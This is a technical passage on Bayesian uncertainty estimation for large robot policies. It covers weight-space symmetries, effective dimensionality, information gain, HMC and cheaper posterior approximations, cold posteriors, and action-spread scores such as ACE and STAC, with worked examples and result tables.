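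Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot can plan with the mean of its posterior over rewards. Because of the same symmetry, however, the mean of a posterior over network weights may describe a network that behaves like none of the plausible ones. For example, two ReLU units with incoming weights 1 and −1 can together compute |x|, and they still do so after swapping places. If both orders are equally likely, the mean of each incoming weight is zero, and a network with those weights outputs zero for every x. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) finds a related problem in approximate posteriors with a single peak, which can settle between equivalent peaks of the true posterior and make predictions worse.

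Large robot policies contain transformers, which have redundancies of their own. A transformer uses attention heads to decide which parts of its input to combine. Each head compares vectors called queries and keys, and only their products affect the result. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that one can therefore multiply a head's query weights by any invertible matrix and adjust its key weights to compensate, leaving the head's output unchanged. The same freedom exists between the weights that produce a head's values and those that produce its output. If these vectors have 64 entries, each of the two matrices has 4,096 free numbers, so each head has 8,192 redundant directions.

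*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) derives the same freedom for grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, but there it applies once per group instead of once per head. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that other parts of a transformer, such as its normalisation layers, generally reduce the full symmetry. Therefore, 8,192 is an upper estimate for heads of this size.

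### Counting what the data determined

One response is to count only the directions that the data have pinned down. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived a measure of this kind that MacKay had applied to neural networks in 1992. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, whose eigenvalues λᵢ measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The effective dimensionality is

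N = λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + … + λ_k/(λ_k + z)

where z is a positive constant (unrelated to the obstacle's height). A direction adds nearly 1 if its curvature is much larger than z and nearly 0 if it is much smaller. In the example of the arm, the eigenvalues are 100, 0 and 0. With z = 1, the effective dimensionality is 0.99, so the demonstrations have determined about one direction out of three.

Maddox and colleagues proved that in a linear model with k weights and n data points, where n is less than k, the posterior keeps the prior's variance in k − n directions. Moving the weights along these directions doesn't change the model's predictions on the training data. To test whether something similar holds for a neural network, they trained one with 2,181 parameters to classify 1,000 points arranged in a spiral, then moved its weights in random combinations of the 500 directions with the least curvature.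 The network still labelled every point the same way after a move half as long as the weight vector, but a move about 100 times shorter in the three most curved directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

The experiment is good evidence that a trained network can have hundreds of directions in weight space that hardly affect its behaviour. But the network had only two inputs, so the experiment can't establish that such directions would still have little effect when a robot's cameras show something new.

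Maddox and colleagues acknowledged that rescaling weights can change the effective dimensionality, so they compared only networks with the same parameterisation. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) confirms this limitation with an image classification experiment in which reparameterising a network changed the measured sharpness of its loss but not how well it generalised. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, still defends effective dimensionality as a useful intuition, but says that it isn't by itself a bound on a network's error and that flatness is only one influence on generalisation.

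Another line of work replaces the Hessian. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant is ill-defined for neural networks. The Gaussian entropy is also ill-defined unless a prior limits the redundant directions, whose variance is otherwise infinite. The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the allowed loss falls. A direction in which the loss grows as the square of the distance contributes ½, and a redundant direction contributes 0. A direction in which the loss grows as the fourth power contributes ¼, although the Hessian is zero there, just as it is in a direction the data do not constrain.

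Muta and Imaizumi (2026) proved in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that twice this coefficient is at least the rank of the Hessian, which is at least the effective dimensionality. The coefficient also stays the same under any smooth change of variables, unlike measures based on the Hessian's eigenvalues.

It is therefore a better count of what the data have determined, but it is still one number for a whole network. A robot meeting its first obstacle needs a measure of whether its uncertainty about c affects its next action.

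### Information gain avoids these problems

Information gain doesn't have the faults of weight entropy. It is the difference between the entropy of the weights before and after a new demonstration, so anything that adds the same amount to both entropies cancels out. In the example, a − b adds 1.42 nats to both. Rescaling the weights also adds the same constant to both, as do the equivalent orderings of the hidden units.

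Information gain also depends on the scene. For the arm, the gain from one more demonstration is

½ ln(1 + V/σ²)

Here V is the variance in the predicted speed that comes from uncertainty about the weights, and σ² = 1 is the variance between demonstrations. Without an obstacle, V is about 0.02 and the information gain is 0.01 nats. With an obstacle of height 1, V is about 1.02 and the gain is 0.35 nats. Information gain thus distinguishes the untested weight c from the redundant direction a − b, although both have the same posterior variance.

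Both V and σ² describe speeds, so the symmetry of mutual information again lets us avoid computing the entropy of the weights. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used this symmetry in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* to build a general method, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), which picks the input on which individually confident models disagree most.

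Houlsby and colleagues needed such a method because they worked with Gaussian processes, whose function space has infinitely many dimensions. Posterior entropy is poorly defined there, but the entropy of a yes-or-no answer is easy to compute. BALD also uses only the current posterior, whereas choosing among 500 scenes with ten possible answers each by calculating weight entropy directly would require up to 5,000 updated posteriors.

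Unlike BALD, maximum entropy sampling uses only the total predictive entropy, so in classification it can keep selecting inputs whose labels are inherently noisy.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that when an agent receives an extra reward for learning how its environment works, and that reward is based on information gain, the reward falls to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain. Weight entropy has no such end point, because the entropy contributed by redundant directions never shrinks. A robot that asked for demonstrations until its weight entropy was low might therefore never stop, but it would stop if it used information gain instead.

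The objection therefore applies to raw weight entropy, not to Bayesian information gain. But the gain for an untested scene is reliable only if the prior is. The 50 demonstrations contain no information about c, so the robot's uncertainty about obstacles comes entirely from the prior variance of 1. If the engineer had chosen 0.01 instead, the gain with an obstacle would have been about 0.015 nats, and the robot would have treated the scene as almost familiar.

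### Priors over functions

Such a variance is hard to choose well for a real network. *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (2025) explains that a network's complexity obscures what a prior on its weights implies for its outputs. Researchers therefore usually give every weight an independent, zero-mean Gaussian prior. *laplax* (2025), which describes a software library for approximate posteriors, says that formulating a good prior on weights that have no interpretation is virtually impossible.

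An alternative is to place the prior on functions. *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) points out that predictions depend only on the mapping from inputs to outputs, so inference can target that mapping directly. All settings of a and b with the same sum then count as one function, as do all orderings of a layer's hidden units. A Gaussian process prior can also make uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. Keller and colleagues contrast this with ensembles and other weight-based methods, which define a prior over functions only implicitly.

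Researchers often work with a function's values at a finite set of inputs, as *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) describes. The entropy of these values is still a poor measure of uncertainty, because it depends on which inputs the engineer picks. Without an obstacle, for instance, the arm's predicted speed at x = 2 is exactly twice its predicted speed at x = 1, so the joint entropy of the two speeds is minus infinity, however uncertain the robot is about either. Information gain avoids this problem too, so a function-space prior complements it but doesn't make posterior entropy suitable as a general-purpose score.

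Function-space priors are also hard to use. According to *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes*, the probability density of a flexible prior over functions is rarely available or tractable. Gaussian processes are easier to work with, but they require a rule for how similar two inputs are. *laplax* recommends function-space priors particularly for scientific problems, where researchers often know in advance that a function is periodic or what happens at its boundaries. A robot designer seldom has comparable knowledge about camera images. Two kitchens may require the same movement even though they look very different, and an obstacle that changes only a few pixels may require the robot to move differently.

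### Samples and comparisons

To use information gain for a large policy, an engineer still needs samples from the posterior over weights or functions. Sampling is easier than the number of peaks in the weight posterior suggests, because symmetry makes many peaks represent the same functions. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) cites a theoretical result that a small selection of peaks is enough to recover the exact predictive distribution.

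The engineer also has to compare the actions that the sampled policies produce. BALD relies on outputs that are usually low-dimensional, such as a yes-or-no answer, whereas one of SmolVLA's action chunks contains 350 numbers. Römer and colleagues express the mutual information as the average divergence between each sampled policy's action distribution and the average of those distributions. They consider the standard way of estimating such divergences to require too much computation to be practical in high dimensions for flow-matching policies, which turn random noise into actions by following a learned velocity field.

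## Can the posterior of a large network be computed, and does it help when it is?

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, but researchers can approximate it. For small image classifiers, they have come close to the exact posterior by using an enormous amount of computation. These close approximations improved predictions on familiar images but often worsened predictions on corrupted ones, which is a serious drawback for a robot.

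### Why the posterior has no formula

For weights θ and training data D, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / Z, where Z = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

The numerator is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights, because it only requires running the network on the training data. Z is the sum of the numerator over every possible setting. For a reward model with four weights and ten values for each, a program can add up all 10,000 terms. For SmolVLA's 550 million weights, the same grid would have 10^550,000,000 points. Calculus doesn't give a formula for Z either, because the weights act through many nonlinear layers.

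*Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) describes two ways around the integral, sampling and optimisation. Sampling works because Z cancels when a program compares two settings of the weights, as it did for the small reward models. But Z returns if an engineer wants the posterior entropy, which is

H = log Z − E[log p(D | θ) p(θ)]

Samples from the posterior provide the average on the right but not log Z, so even a perfect sampler would leave the entropy unknown. The samples would still be useful for information gain, which can be estimated without log Z.

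### Sampling the posterior almost exactly

The random proposals that work for small reward models fail in a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, because a change big enough to matter almost always makes the fit worse. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient to make better proposals. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where probable weights lie low, gives the particle a random push and simulates its motion. The simulation takes many small "leapfrog" steps, each needing a gradient over the whole training set. The program then accepts or rejects the new position in a way that corrects for simulation errors. Given enough time, the samples follow the true posterior.

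Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, using 40,960 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset. Each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps, or about an hour on 512 of Google's TPUv3 chips. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. Including the discarded samples, the run took about 61 million passes through the training images, compared with 500 for training one network in the usual way.

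SmolVLA has about 2,000 times as many weights as ResNet-20. If the time per step grew only in proportion to the number of weights, one sample would take 12 weeks on the same hardware. For a policy with 6 billion weights, it would take two and a half years. The actual times would be longer, since robot datasets are much larger than 40,960 small images. A machine a hundred times faster would still need most of a day for each SmolVLA sample. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues call HMC impractical for most realistic uses and recommend it as a reference for judging methods that need less compute.

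Even this run may not have covered the whole posterior. A standard check compares variation between chains with variation within each one. By this check, the three chains agreed closely on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 but clearly differed on some weights. The samples are therefore better evidence about the network's predictions than about the distribution of its weights.

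### Cheaper approximations

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The engineer chooses a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member q that is closest to the posterior, by maximising

E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p(θ))

The first term is higher when the weights fit the data, and the second, a KL divergence, penalises departures from the prior. The mean-field version gives each weight an independent Gaussian, so it stores only a mean and a variance per weight.

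Treating the weights as independent distorts the estimated variances. For the robot arm whose speed is (a + b)x, 50 demonstrations determined the sum of a and b but not the difference. The true posterior variance of a is about 0.5, because b can compensate for changes in a. The mean-field approximation cannot represent this compensation, so it gives each weight a variance of only about 0.02. The predicted speed at x = 1 then has a variance of 0.04, twice the correct value.

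Monte Carlo dropout is cheaper still. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. If the engineer leaves it on during use and runs the network T times on the same input, the outputs ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T will vary around their mean ȳ. Empleo and colleagues give the usual estimate of their variance:

[(ŷ₁ − ȳ)² + … + (ŷ_T − ȳ)²] / T

Both methods can miss a gap in the data. Suppose a robot has practised grasping cups at the left and right ends of a table but never in the middle. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They proved that there are simple cases in which neither method can be much more uncertain in the middle than at the ends. For dropout, the reason is that the output is a sum over the units that stay on, so its variance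 is proportional to

w₁²h₁(x)² + … + w_n²h_n(x)²

where hᵢ(x) is the output of unit i before dropout and wᵢ is its outgoing weight. Each term is either flat or curves upwards as x changes, so the total can't peak between the two ends. Deeper networks can represent the missing uncertainty, but Foong and colleagues found that variational training may still fail to produce it.

The Laplace approximation takes a trained network and places a Gaussian around its weights, narrow in directions where the loss curves sharply and wide where the loss is flat. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) argues for this general strategy of building on ordinary deep learning, because maximum likelihood training scales to large networks and datasets and Bayesian inference does not.

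A full Laplace approximation needs a covariance for every pair of weights. Factored versions store two small matrices per layer and ignore covariances between weights in different layers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces the storage from a trillion numbers to 2 million. Last-layer versions treat the earlier layers as fixed. The table gives the storage each method would need for SmolVLA in addition to the trained weights, at four bytes per number. The last row assumes a final layer with 7,000 weights.

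| Method | What it stores | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|
| HMC with 720 samples | 720 copies of the weights | 1.6 terabytes |
| Mean-field variational inference | One variance per weight | 2.2 gigabytes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Nothing | None |
| Full Laplace | One number per pair of weights | 1.2 million terabytes |
| Last-layer Laplace | One number per pair of final-layer weights | 0.2 gigabytes |

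Most of these methods need extra computation as well as storage, because they run the network once for each sampled set of weights. A flow-matching policy already evaluates its velocity field several times to produce one action chunk. With ten evaluations per chunk and 20 samples of the weights, the robot would need 200 evaluations before it could move.

A last-layer posterior avoids most of that work, but it depends only on the features the earlier layers produce. If those layers produce the same features for a strange obstacle as for an empty table, the uncertainty stays low. Römer and colleagues point out that a last-layer Laplace method for diffusion models approximates the predictions with a Gaussian, which may not suit outputs with several separate peaks. For example, if a robot can pass a post on the left or the right, such a Gaussian would be centred on the post.

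Adapters are another way to reduce the number of uncertain weights. Engineers often fine-tune a large model by keeping each weight matrix W fixed and learning a small correction BA, which is added to W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the correction has rank 8, there are 16,000 weights to learn instead of a million. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applied a Laplace approximation to the adapters of a language model with 7 billion parameters and improved its calibration. The method is computationally practical because it treats the original weights as certain. For a VLA fine-tuned in one kitchen, it could therefore estimate uncertainty about what the model learned from the new demonstrations, but not uncertainty due to gaps in its original training.

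Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, keeps the uncertainty in all the weights but simplifies the shape of the posterior. The proposed posterior has zero variance in directions that change the network's outputs on the training data and a variance of one in all other directions. For the arm trained without obstacles, it would give the predicted speed a variance of 0 in a clear scene and 1 when an obstacle of height 1 appears, compared with exact values of 0.02 and 1.02. Miani developed one algorithm that draws samples from this posterior and another that computes the predictive variance directly from a compressed summary. Neither has to store the full covariance matrix. Miani reports state-of-the-art calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs for large models, but calls the underlying assumptions "arguably extreme".

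### Accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used the HMC samples as a reference to test whether a more accurate posterior gives better predictions. They compared HMC with several methods that need less computation, including stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to ordinary training steps and skips the accept-or-reject correction. The table shows the results for ResNet-20 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on versions degraded by noise, blur and other corruptions. The last column gives the share of ordinary images on which each method chose the same class as HMC. For HMC itself, it gives the agreement between one chain and the other two.

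| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images (%) | Accuracy, corrupted images (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 94.0 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.5 |
| Average of 50 trained networks | 88.5 | 77.0 | 91.5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| One trained network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 85.5 |

On ordinary images, HMC beats a single network by about six percentage points but barely beats SGLD, which needs a tiny fraction of the computation. On corrupted images, HMC does no better than a single network and much worse than the approximations that need less computation. The robustness of these approximations therefore can't come from matching the posterior closely.

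HMC was somewhat better than the average of 50 networks at recognising unfamiliar images. The researchers showed the network house numbers, which it had never seen in training, and measured how often it was less confident about a random house number than about a random CIFAR-10 image. The figure was 88% for HMC and 85% for the average. A specialised method based on distance from the training data reached 99%.

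An accurate posterior could therefore be somewhat useful for telling a robot when to ask for help, even where acting on the posterior's average prediction would be unwise. But this experiment gives little reason to use HMC, since a detector that needs much less computation did better.

### Weights that the training data never tested

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why the near-exact posterior performs so badly on corrupted images. Its simplest example uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are always black (value zero). A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero, so the training data contain no information about it. If that weight is independent of the others under the prior, its posterior is identical to its prior. When noise brightens the corner of a new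 image, each sampled network multiplies the noise by a weight drawn at random from the prior and passes the result on.

Ordinary training avoids this problem. It usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes any weight that doesn't improve the fit towards zero. The trained network then ignores the corner pixels.

When the robot averages over many samples, the effects of random weights cancel in a linear model, but a nonlinear unit can shift the average. In the arm example, the speed includes a term cz for an obstacle of height z. Positive and negative values of the untested weight c cancel, so the average speed is unchanged. Suppose instead that a network contains ReLU(cz), where z was always zero in training and c still has its prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If z is now 1, half the samples output zero and the rest output positive numbers, so the average is about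 0.4. The averaged prediction has moved, although nothing in the data supports the change.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proved that the same thing happens whenever the training inputs are constant along some direction, even if no single pixel is constant. To test this on MNIST, they added noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This made the posterior's average prediction much worse but hardly affected an ordinarily trained network. With noise along the 50 directions of most variation, the two were about equally robust.

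The posterior can be much less accurate than an ordinarily trained network. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the posterior for ResNet-20 reached 44% accuracy, against 69% for one ordinarily trained network. When a small convolutional network trained on MNIST was tested on photographs of house numbers, the posterior was almost 20 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training. These experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a robot policy. But the proofs concern a network's first layer and its inputs, and robots often meet inputs that vary in ways the training data didn't. If one edge of every training image shows the same bare wall, the demonstrations can't determine how the robot should respond when someone leans a broom there.

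The broom may be harmless, but an obstacle in the arm's path is not. The demonstrations tested neither, so the robot can only get this distinction from its prior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs didn't vary. With this prior, the posterior's predictions were competitive with an average of independently trained networks in several tests, but on images with altered contrast they were still worse than those of an ordinarily trained network.

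This remedy has a drawback for a robot that uses uncertainty to ask for help. All the demonstrations had z = 0, so the new prior would give c a variance close to zero. The arm would then act steadily around both the broom and the obstacle, without asking about either.

### Cold posteriors

A different result suggested that something was wrong with the posterior even on familiar images. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, raised the posterior to a power:

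p_T(θ | D) ∝ [p(D | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

A "temperature" T of 1 gives the ordinary posterior. Lower temperatures give a sharper one, as if the learner had seen every example 1/T times. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single trained network, while temperatures below 1/10 gave much better results. A text classifier showed the same pattern. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had quietly used a similar adjustment, for example by multiplying the KL term in variational inference by a factor between 1/2 and 1/100,000.

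Lowering the temperature also lowers a robot's estimate of its own uncertainty. In the arm example, setting T = 0.1 cuts every variance to a tenth of its value, including the variance of the untested weight c. An engineer who chose that temperature for its accuracy on familiar scenes would also make the robot less likely to ask about an obstacle.

Wenzel and colleagues looked for the cause in the sampling method, the likelihood and the prior. Their sampler agreed well with HMC on small networks, so they considered it accurate enough. They were more suspicious of the prior. When they drew random weights from it, each resulting network assigned almost all images to the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect.

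Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues traced most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, in which engineers add flipped or shifted copies of the training images. Without augmentation, they found no need for a cold posterior, and T = 1 gave the text classifier the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried. They argue that augmentation adds data that the ordinary likelihood doesn't count, so some sharpening of the posterior may be reasonable.

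Later work makes a single cause unlikely. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors on its own. Curation here means keeping only examples whose labels are clear, which makes the labels more reliable than the likelihood assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation accounts for only part of the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues more generally that a cold posterior can improve predictions only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it doesn't follow the data closely enough. Either a badly chosen prior or a badly chosen likelihood can cause underfitting, so an engineer can't tell from this diagnosis which one to fix.

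### Demonstrations that break the likelihood

Robot demonstrations also create the opposite problem. The usual likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded actions, as though each were independent evidence. But an expert who moves a little fast at one moment will probably still be moving fast a tenth of a second later.

Suppose each of 50 demonstrations has 200 timesteps, and the expert's deviations from their average speed at any two timesteps of the same demonstration have a correlation of 0.5. Each demonstration then carries as much information about the average as

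200 / (1 + 199 × 0.5) ≈ 2

independent timesteps. A likelihood that counts all 10,000 timesteps separately would make the posterior variance about 100 times too small. The remedy is a temperature above 1, which weakens the evidence. Wenzel and colleagues mention that statisticians have studied such posteriors for models that don't match the data. A team that trains on correlated demonstrations and augmented camera images has one reason to raise the temperature and another to lower it. Accuracy on held-out timesteps from the same demonstrations may not settle the matter, because those timesteps are correlated with the training data too.

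Experts also change what they do, as the one in the whiteboard task did. Suppose an expert gives 50 demonstrations at a speed of 1 with the arm at x = 1, then decides that 2 would be better and gives five more at that speed. If the likelihood assumes one constant preference, the posterior has a mean of 1.08 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so the speed the expert now wants is about seven standard deviations from the mean. The posterior is narrow because there are 55 demonstrations and the model doesn't allow for a change of preference, so an exact calculation would give the same wrong answer as a good approximation.

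### The case for Bayesian deep learning

Wenzel and colleagues asked why a more accurate approximation would be useful if the true posterior is poor. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reply that accurate posteriors gave the best results on most of the problems they studied, which should motivate researchers to look for more efficient ways of computing them. In *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that researchers concentrate on accuracy in large image and language datasets and neglect uncertainty, active learning and learning that continues as new data arrive. They also propose combining Bayesian methods with large pretrained models instead of replacing those models.

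Robots need these neglected abilities, so the argument is somewhat persuasive here. It is stronger for choosing demonstrations than for controlling a robot in an unfamiliar scene. Disagreement about untested weights helps an engineer choose demonstrations, because a new demonstration can settle it, but it can distort the averaged action when the robot has to act.

The computation required also remains an obstacle. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no publicised industrial use of Bayesian neural networks in early 2020, and Miani wrote in 2026 that the trade-off between scalability and quality still prevents widespread adoption.

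Faster computers would narrow the gap between an approximation and the exact posterior, but they would not give a robot the information that a broom against the wall matters less than an obstacle in its path, or that 200 timesteps came from one demonstration. The posterior that lost 25 percentage points on pixelated images came from the most accurate sampler available. The prior on untested weights caused the loss, so drawing more samples would not have recovered it.

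## Can the spread of a policy's own actions replace the posterior?

The spread of one policy's actions is much easier to obtain than a posterior, but it mostly reflects how varied the demonstrations were. It can help predict failures on familiar tasks, but it can't reliably be used to tell whether the policy has never learned what to do.

Many large policies already produce a distribution over actions, so measuring its spread looks like an easy alternative to computing a posterior. A flow-matching policy turns different random noise into different action chunks, so an engineer can run it 20 times on the same camera images and compare the results. Other policies output actions as tokens, much as a language model outputs words, and give every possible token a probability, so a single run is enough to measure the spread.

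### What one policy leaves out

When demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and right equally often, a policy that imitates them accurately keeps an entropy of 1 bit however many demonstrations it sees. A robot that asks for help whenever entropy exceeds half a bit would therefore ask every time it carried a cup past a post, even though both routes are safe.

Suppose every demonstrator went left, and someone later parks a trolley on the left. If the policy ignores the trolley, all 20 samples go left and the entropy is zero. Römer and colleagues warn of this pattern in large policies, which they say tend to take erratic actions confidently in unfamiliar situations.

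In the decomposition of predictive entropy, the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part. With only one set of weights θ, these are equal:

I = H[p(a | o, θ)] − H[p(a | o, θ)] = 0

The result is zero for every observation, including the trolley. A single policy's spread can still correlate with missing knowledge, because a network may produce more scattered actions in scenes it hasn't seen, though ordinary training doesn't require it to.

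Spread is more useful when the instruction is ambiguous, as with the block and the two holes, but you can't tell that case from the one with the post by looking at the score.

### The cost of an exact entropy

Even the entropy of one policy is hard to compute when its actions are continuous. A SmolVLA action chunk is a point in 350 dimensions, so dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 10^350 cells. If we sample 20 chunks, they will fall into 20 different cells unless they are nearly identical. The entropy estimated from the counts will then be log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, however far apart the chunks are.

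An engineer could avoid counting by averaging −log p(a | o) over sampled chunks. But a flow-matching policy doesn't output this likelihood. It starts from noise x₀ with a known density p₀ and moves it along a velocity field v, which changes the density on the way:

log p(a | o) = log p₀(x₀) − ∫₀¹ div v(x_s, o) ds

Here s runs from 0 at the noise to 1 at the finished action. The divergence, div v, is the sum of 350 derivatives, one for each dimension:

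div v = ∂v₁/∂x₁ + … + ∂v₃₅₀/∂x₃₅₀

The divergence is positive where the field pushes neighbouring points apart, which lowers the density. SmolVLA takes ten steps from noise to action, so calculating the divergence exactly takes 3,500 derivatives for one chunk and 70,000 for 20 chunks. Producing a chunk takes only ten evaluations of the field. Römer and colleagues rejected the standard way of comparing flow-matching policies because of this extra computation.

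A random estimate of the divergence needs one derivative calculation per step instead of 350, but it adds noise. Multiplying the matrix of derivatives on both sides by a random vector of +1s and −1s gives a number whose average is the divergence. The final result would also be a differential entropy, which can change a lot for trivial reasons. If the spread of one gripper command narrowed from 0.1 to 0.001, the total could fall by 6.6 bits with no visible change in behaviour.

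### Cheaper scores

Action-chunk entropy (ACE) avoids the 350 dimensions by treating each timestep separately and using only the first three action numbers, which control the gripper's position. The engineer samples several chunks and divides this three-dimensional space into cells. If P_t(b) is the share of samples in cell b at timestep t, and a chunk has T timesteps, then

ACE = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_b P_t(b) log₂ P_t(b)

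The size of the cells affects what the score measures. Römer and colleagues make each cell 3% as wide as the range of the samples along each axis, so doubling every sample's distance from the average would also double the cell width and leave the score unchanged. The score therefore measures how evenly the actions scatter, regardless of whether they differ by millimetres or decimetres. The original ACE used fixed cells, which performed worse in their experiments.

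Token entropy suits policies that output actions as tokens. OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, chooses one of 256 bins for each of the seven numbers in an action, so the entropy of each choice is at most 8 bits. Token entropy does not account for the distance between bins. An even split between two neighbouring bins hardly affects the motion, but it has the same 1-bit entropy as an even split between hard left and hard right.

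SmolVLA has no action tokens, so its "token entropy" is something else. Römer and colleagues compute it from the vision-language backbone's predictions of the next item in its own input, which contains images, the robot's state and the instruction. They also test perplexity, which measures how surprising the backbone finds the n tokens of the instruction:

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + … + log p_n)/n]

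If each token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Unusual wording can raise perplexity even when the robot can do the task well. Neither score uses the robot's actions, so a poor result for them on SmolVLA isn't evidence against the entropy of action tokens in OpenVLA.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia and colleagues, 2024) introduced STAC, which compares a policy's predictions made at different times. In one of Römer and colleagues' simulations, SmolVLA predicts 50 actions, carries out the first 25 and then predicts 50 more. The last 25 actions of the first prediction cover the same timesteps as the first 25 of the second, and STAC measures how much the two action distributions differ over those timesteps.

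A policy that keeps splitting evenly between left and right is consistent, so variety alone doesn't raise its STAC score. But the score can rise when the robot commits to the left, even though nothing is wrong, because all its new action chunks go left while half the old ones went right. A robot that drives steadily into the trolley gets a low score because its actions are consistent. Agia and colleagues also used a separate vision-language model to monitor task progress, which can catch some of these consistent failures.

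A policy can also learn to predict its own variance. Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, trained a VLA with about 6 billion parameters to output both a velocity v̄ and the logarithm of a variance, ρ. For a target velocity u, the loss for each action number is

½ exp(−ρ)(v̄ − u)² + ½ρ

The first term penalises errors, especially when the predicted variance is small. The second stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. The loss is lowest when exp(ρ) equals the average squared error, so the network learns how large its errors usually are in situations like the current one.

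Valid alternatives also raise the error. Suppose the demonstrators steer past the post with an action of −1 or +1, equally often. At the start of the flow, the input is pure noise and doesn't indicate which side the demonstrator chose. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is therefore 0, which steers straight at the post, and its squared error is 1 whichever side the demonstrator chose. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty.

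The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well LM-X's predicted variance identifies actions with large errors, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Pretraining on more than 20,000 hours of robot data raised it from 0.49 to 0.59. A random detector's value equals the share of actions that have large errors, so 0.59 is impressive only if such errors are rare. LM-X also warned of failures an average of 1.54 seconds in advance. However, it predicts task progress and the next event in addition to variance, so the warning can't be attributed to the variance alone.

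### Correlation with task success

A score that is useful for choosing which tasks need more demonstrations should be higher on tasks where the policy fails. Römer and colleagues applied their rank-correlation test to ten long tasks from LIBERO, a simulation benchmark of household manipulation. Keller and colleagues later repeated the test with SmolVLA.

The table gives the correlations with the sign reversed, so 1 is a perfect result. The last column gives the repeat's results. X-VLA has 900 million parameters, and FastWAM, which also learns to predict video, has 6 billion.

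| Score | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM | SmolVLA, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Token entropy (of the input) | 0.10 | – | – | −0.09 |
| Perplexity (of the instruction) | −0.04 | – | – | −0.14 |

ACE has a moderate correlation for SmolVLA, but its correlation has the wrong sign for FastWAM, whose actions were more scattered on tasks where it succeeded more often. The scores computed from SmolVLA's input are nearly useless. By comparison, velocity-field disagreement, which compares two policies, reached 0.71 in the original SmolVLA experiment and 0.75 in the repeat.

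ACE's figure of 0.43 is an average of two very different results. When SmolVLA had seen demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks, ACE reached 0.72. After ten rounds of adding randomly chosen demonstrations, ACE's figure fell to 0.15. The standard deviation between the three training runs was 0.28, so the later figure is hard to distinguish from zero.

Keller and colleagues explain the fall by comparing ACE with the number of demonstrations of each task. At first, the policy's actions were more scattered on the seven tasks it hadn't seen, so ACE ranked tasks roughly by demonstration count, with a correlation of 0.64. Once every task had some demonstrations, that correlation fell to 0.21, while the correlation for velocity-field disagreement was still 0.82.

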